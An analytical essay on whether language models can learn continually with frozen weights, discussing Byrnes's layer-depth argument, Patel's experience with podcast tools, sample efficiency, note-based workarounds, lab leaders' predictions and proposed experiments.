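One reader objected to the definition of learning, arguing that an agent with a database can keep recording and using new facts indefinitely, which seems to be enough. Byrnes replied with the example of Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who has to invent a cheaper laser scanner using a database drawn from a thousand textbooks. Grog could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. This is convincing about Grog, but a doctoral student's field is seldom entirely new, and a model has usually trained on its textbooks. Another reader made a similar point about AI research, suggesting that many of the remaining discoveries may not need new concepts as deep as those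 of linear algebra.

The premise about layers is correct, though incomplete. When a model processes a new token, layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 60 computed. So a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can't be longer than the number of layers, which might be 100, far too few for a million successive rounds of learning.

A model can perform more steps in sequence by writing, because each token it writes goes back in at the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 steps in sequence. But the upper layers can pass their results back to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, while the network's internal state at that point consists of thousands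 of numbers.

So the dispute is really about whether words can carry a new concept. The reader who pressed Byrnes hardest suggested that a model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation, and then use the keys and values stored for that explanation much as it uses its weights. Some simple algebra supports the comparison. Suppose a table of weights $W$ receives the list of numbers $a$ for some token when the explanation is absent, and $b$ when it is present. Then

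$$Wb=(W+\Delta W)\,a,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W(b-a)a^{\mathsf T}}{a^{\mathsf T}a}.$$

If all three are single numbers, with $W=3$, $a=2$ and $b=4$, the output is $3 \times 4 = 12$. A weight of 6 would produce the same output from the original input of 2, so reading the explanation has the same effect as changing the weight from 3 to 6. But the equation holds for any $a$ and $b$ as long as $a$ isn't zero, so it doesn't show that the change is useful. The change also differs from token to token and disappears when the text is removed.

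Byrnes answers that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that if the model can't make sense of those in one pass, adding its own notes only makes the textbook longer. His opponent thinks training could teach a model to write explanations that its lower layers absorb quickly, and to try a different explanation when the first doesn't work.

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives Byrnes some support. It tested models on artificial languages that they were unlikely to have seen in training, each generated by a simple machine with random rules. When the models had to learn a language from examples in the context window, they did worse than very simple language models. However, the tested models were older, and learning these languages doesn't require building concepts on other concepts. The result may reflect trouble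 with unfamiliar patterns more than a limit on how deeply models can build such concepts.

The 17-million-line Lean proof that Levent Alpöge released in November is some evidence that the learning gap isn't built in. The proof is too long for a context window, so Claude probably built the later parts on results it had written down earlier. If the weights stayed fixed throughout, written results can support an extremely long chain of reasoning. But Lean could check every step, and Alpöge guided the work for months. Before this proof, Byrnes had cited an impression among mathematicians that models weren't producing useful new concepts, and it isn't yet clear whether the proof needed any.

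Readers also offered counterexamples to the claim that nothing can replace running the learning steps. One cited experiments in which a transformer studied records of another program learning and then seemed to learn by itself. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, then beating it yourself in two. The watcher has learned the opponent's weak point rather than how to learn. A better test would cut off the records while the other program was still mediocre and check whether the transformer went on to surpass everything in them. The reader conceded that the graph he had cited didn't show the transformer doing this.

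Another reader trained a small network to imitate a learner that chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning until step 100. This exception is real but tiny, because the learner only has to keep a tally for each machine.

Other replies pointed to networks like Doc-to-LoRA's, which turn text into weight updates. They don't contradict the premises, because the weights are no longer frozen. Byrnes called them "cool ideas" but didn't think they qualified as real continual learning, by which he means learning that can grow from nothing to expertise and keep building on itself. The evidence so far supports him, since accuracy collapsed when Derehag combined the updates from several documents. Byrnes accepts that a model that kept training on its own output would be a real continual learner, but he doubts that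 a closed group of such models would come up with useful new concepts.

### Feedback that doesn't last

Models can also fail to learn things much simpler than a branch of mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he rated their work five out of ten on short, text-only tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. It bothered him that the tools didn't get better with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

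Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away after the first mistake and gives the next pupil written advice. However refined the advice became, no beginner could play Charlie Parker just by reading it. Models did improve within a session. After Patel rewrote several of its paragraphs, a model would start to suggest good ones, but it lost this sense of his style by the next session. Summarizing the session didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

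Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, rather than because of their raw intelligence. He thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could understand his preferences as well after six months as a human editor would.

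Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast problems, but companies hadn't made this easy. In his view, most useful tasks were limited by something else, such as models getting confused. A co-author of the forecasting scenario AI 2027 saw a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then, so that advances that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would come years earlier.

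In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel doesn't think training models separately for each task is the solution. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. But Patel argues that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and has small tasks of its own, so building a training program for each task would cost more than it was worth.

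This point applies to research groups better than the saxophone example does, because students pick up hundreds of small skills specific to their group without anyone planning a course. But the argument is about what was practical for users, and it doesn't show that models can't learn such skills. An adviser might also accept a model that needs the same correction every week if it does a month's work in that time.

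### How many examples does a lesson take?

Training a model for each small task would be much easier if a few examples were enough. Models usually need far more examples than people do, and some researchers think this is the real sign that something is missing. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning efficiently from training data. Developers may mainly have given them more and better data.

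Dario Amodei accepts that there is a gap. In a February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, while people don't see trillions of words. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by age 20. A training set of ten trillion words is about 45,000 times as large.

Amodei thinks this comparison may be misleading, because a person's brain starts with structure from evolution, while a model's weights start as random numbers. Pretraining would then correspond partly to evolution and partly to a person's education. That is plausible, but it doesn't help a research group that has few examples for a model to learn from. If a student changes how she works after ruining two samples by overheating them, a model that needed a thousand times as many failures would have to ruin 2,000.

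In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel also sets out the optimists' reply. They argue that even if models are only a millionth as efficient as people during training, developers spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. The important thing is then how well a model learns within a session, which has been improving. This reply addresses the cost of training, but it assumes that a model can learn what it needs from its context window, which Byrnes denies for anything deep.

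A developer can also pool the experience of many copies of a model. If 1,000 laboratories each used a copy and each copy ruined two samples, a developer with permission to use the records could train every copy on all 2,000 failures. But pooling can't help a copy learn a habit that only one laboratory has.

Greenblatt divides the gap into two abilities that developers are already improving: recognising reliably whether one has done well, and learning more from each attempt. He estimates that a human lifetime takes about $3\times10^{23}$ calculations and that training runs would soon take $10^{27}$, over 3,000 times as many. If models could learn as efficiently as people while using about as much computation as a brain, training runs of that size would produce vastly superhuman systems. So even if present methods will always need more data than people do, models could still reach a PhD student's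 level wherever developers can get enough data and computing power to compensate.

### Notes, and a new model every few months

Some people think workarounds will be enough. A writer on LessWrong calls the idea "prosaic continual learning". After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window, and longer documentation that it can look up. Its weights don't change, but every few months a new model comes out, inherits the notes and documentation, and condenses the notes.

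Suppose the context window holds a million tokens, each task needs 500,000, and each leaves 1,000 tokens of notes. There is room for the notes of

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000-500{,}000}{1{,}000}=500$$

tasks. At ten tasks a day the window fills up in 50 days, by which time a new model may be available. The writer regards this as close to a worst case. With notes of 100 tokens, there would be room for 5,000 tasks, or 500 days of work.

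But the new model has to condense the notes a lot. If it only halves them, they still take up 250,000 tokens, and the window fills up again after 25 days. A window of 1.5 million tokens would be enough to keep the system going, because it would have room for a million tokens of notes. Each 50-day period could start with 500,000 tokens of notes and add another 500,000, and the next model would then halve the total. But if each of seven new models halves every note, a 1,000-token note shrinks to about eight tokens in a year. The details would remain only in the documentation, and the model would look there only if something prompted it to.

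Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out what a fresh copy wouldn't already know and how that copy would interpret each note. The writer suggests training models to do this. A model would finish a task and write notes, then a fresh copy would use those notes on other tasks, and the reward would depend on how well both did. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be unrelated, so that models learned when to ignore their notes. Long notes would reduce the reward. The writer hasn't tested this, but it is meant to address a weakness seen in the benchmarks, where agents' notes often failed to improve their final work.

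Nathan Lambert is also optimistic. In a reply to Patel on Interconnects, he expects that scaling up current systems will eventually produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar case by comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

Notes work well for recording facts, decisions and procedures. They work much worse for things a worker has learned but can't describe, such as how a macrophage looks on this laboratory's slides. A model could store labelled pictures instead, but somebody would have to realise that they were needed. A note also can't easily explain a concept to a reader who lacks the concepts it depends on, and good notes on a difficult calculation don't make a model better at calculating.

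The LessWrong writer accepts that real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. That model is trained on whatever data its developer has, which usually won't include a research group's unpublished notebooks. It would get the group's experience as notes, whereas a student's first year of work makes her more capable in her second.

### What laboratory leaders say

Amodei told Patel that broad training and in-context learning might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. He expected them to get most of the way there even if they fell short. He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, but said it was a little weaker and shorter-term. A million tokens can take a person days or weeks to read.

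Amodei's main evidence came from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and unfamiliarity with the company's programs is not one of the main complaints about Claude Code. A new employee might need six months to understand a large program, while the model reads it into its context window. Patel objected that programming is unusual because so much of what a worker needs is already in the code. Amodei thought this supported his view, because it means that reading can replace months of learning on the job.

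They are probably both right, depending on how much of a job somebody has written down. A theoretical project with complete notes and programs is fairly similar to software, but a laboratory where only one technician can get the old detector to work isn't. Amodei gave no measurements of an agent improving over months. Complaints are also weak evidence, because people complain most about whatever is holding them up now.

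Amodei added that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. The only approach he described was longer context windows, which he considers an engineering problem. Transformer reports that he had already said in August 2025 that there was "some evidence" the problem was less difficult than it seemed. It also reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The benchmarks published this year show little sign of a solution, although they tested only agents with fixed weights. Anthropic may have better systems that it hasn't released.

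Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. He believes the problem is solvable, but that language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Even if he is right, Lampinen's analysis suggests that forgetting is not the hardest part of the problem. Sutton and Amodei both run companies that benefit from optimism about their plans.

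Researchers who work on the methods tend to be more cautious. Ali Behrouz, lead author of the much-discussed Google paper Nested Learning, told an investor that the work might be enough for continual learning, but that he doubted it. The paper's model had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the paper's method probably just made a model forget a little less. He thinks a system that learned like a person would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve, both of which people do in present methods.

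There may never be a clear moment when somebody solves continual learning. Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects AI labs to release something they call continual learning and then improve it for years, as they did with in-context learning after GPT-3.

### Three claims about what is fundamental

People who say that language models can't learn may mean that a model can't learn deeply while its weights are frozen, that developers can't usefully update a model's weights, or that an AI system as a whole can't learn, even if its developer retrains it every few months and runs many copies. The evidence for each of these claims is very different.

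We still don't know whether a model with frozen weights can learn deeply. Such models can clearly learn some things, such as a private rule about starred readings. Byrnes gives a good reason to expect them to struggle with long chains of new concepts, but his argument assumes that notes can't help, which is a prediction. The linear algebra experiment would be the most direct test, but removing every trace of linear algebra from the training data would also remove much of physics, statistics and computing.

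A cheaper test could use an invented branch of mathematics in which each definition depends on the one before. A model with frozen weights would read the definitions, write as many notes as it liked, and try to prove new results that needed 5, 50 or 500 of them. A copy of the model would train on the same material and attempt the same proofs. If the frozen model kept up with the trained copy on the longest chains of definitions, Byrnes would probably be wrong. If it did well on short chains but fell far behind on long ones, no matter what notes it wrote, that would be strong evidence for his view. The results would have to be hard to reach by applying the definitions mechanically, because a model can follow rules that it doesn't understand.

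Like the self-distillation experiments, MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* gives evidence that language models can benefit from weight updates. It describes experiments on extremely hard puzzles, in which updating the weights while solving a problem raised accuracy as much as sixfold over in-context learning alone. The method helped most with structured patterns or completely unfamiliar kinds of data. This supports Byrnes's view that changing the weights does something that context doesn't, at least on some tasks.

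Nobody has publicly shown that a leading model can learn hundreds of small lessons this way over several months, from a few examples each. To test this, a research group could give the same six months of work to two copies of one model. Both would keep notes, but one would also train every night on that day's work. At the end, testers would give both copies new projects from the group and check their older abilities. If the copy that trained overnight was no better than the other at the group's work, or had lost other skills, Patel's complaint would still apply.

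A whole AI system can, literally speaking, learn. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested thinking of ChatGPT as a single learner that has lasted through many models. Users complain about invented legal citations, developers change the training, and later versions invent fewer. People do much of the work, since they notice the failures and decide what to reward. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future in which Claude continuously improves Claude, but says that the company hasn't reached that point and that it isn't inevitable.

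The gap between releases could also shrink. The AI 2027 co-author describes a crude transitional system that receives further training every week and eventually every day, partly on data from its own work. Daily training would be hard to distinguish from continual learning. At present, though, models mostly learn what many users have in common, on a schedule that suits the developer. An adviser who corrects a model in March may get a better model in June, but probably not because of the correction.

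Byrnes imagines that a group of human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for 100 years would emerge with entirely new sciences. He doesn't think language models could do the same. Researchers could try a smaller version of this experiment by sealing copies of a model for six months with computers and the means to retrain themselves, then asking outside experts whether any concept the copies developed made other people's problems easier to solve.

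A research group could test whether the system learns a particular job by giving the same new projects to three successive releases of a model. Each release would attempt the projects once with the notes it had inherited and once without. Better results from later releases without notes would show general progress. If the notes also helped more with each release, the system would be getting better at that group's work from its own experience.
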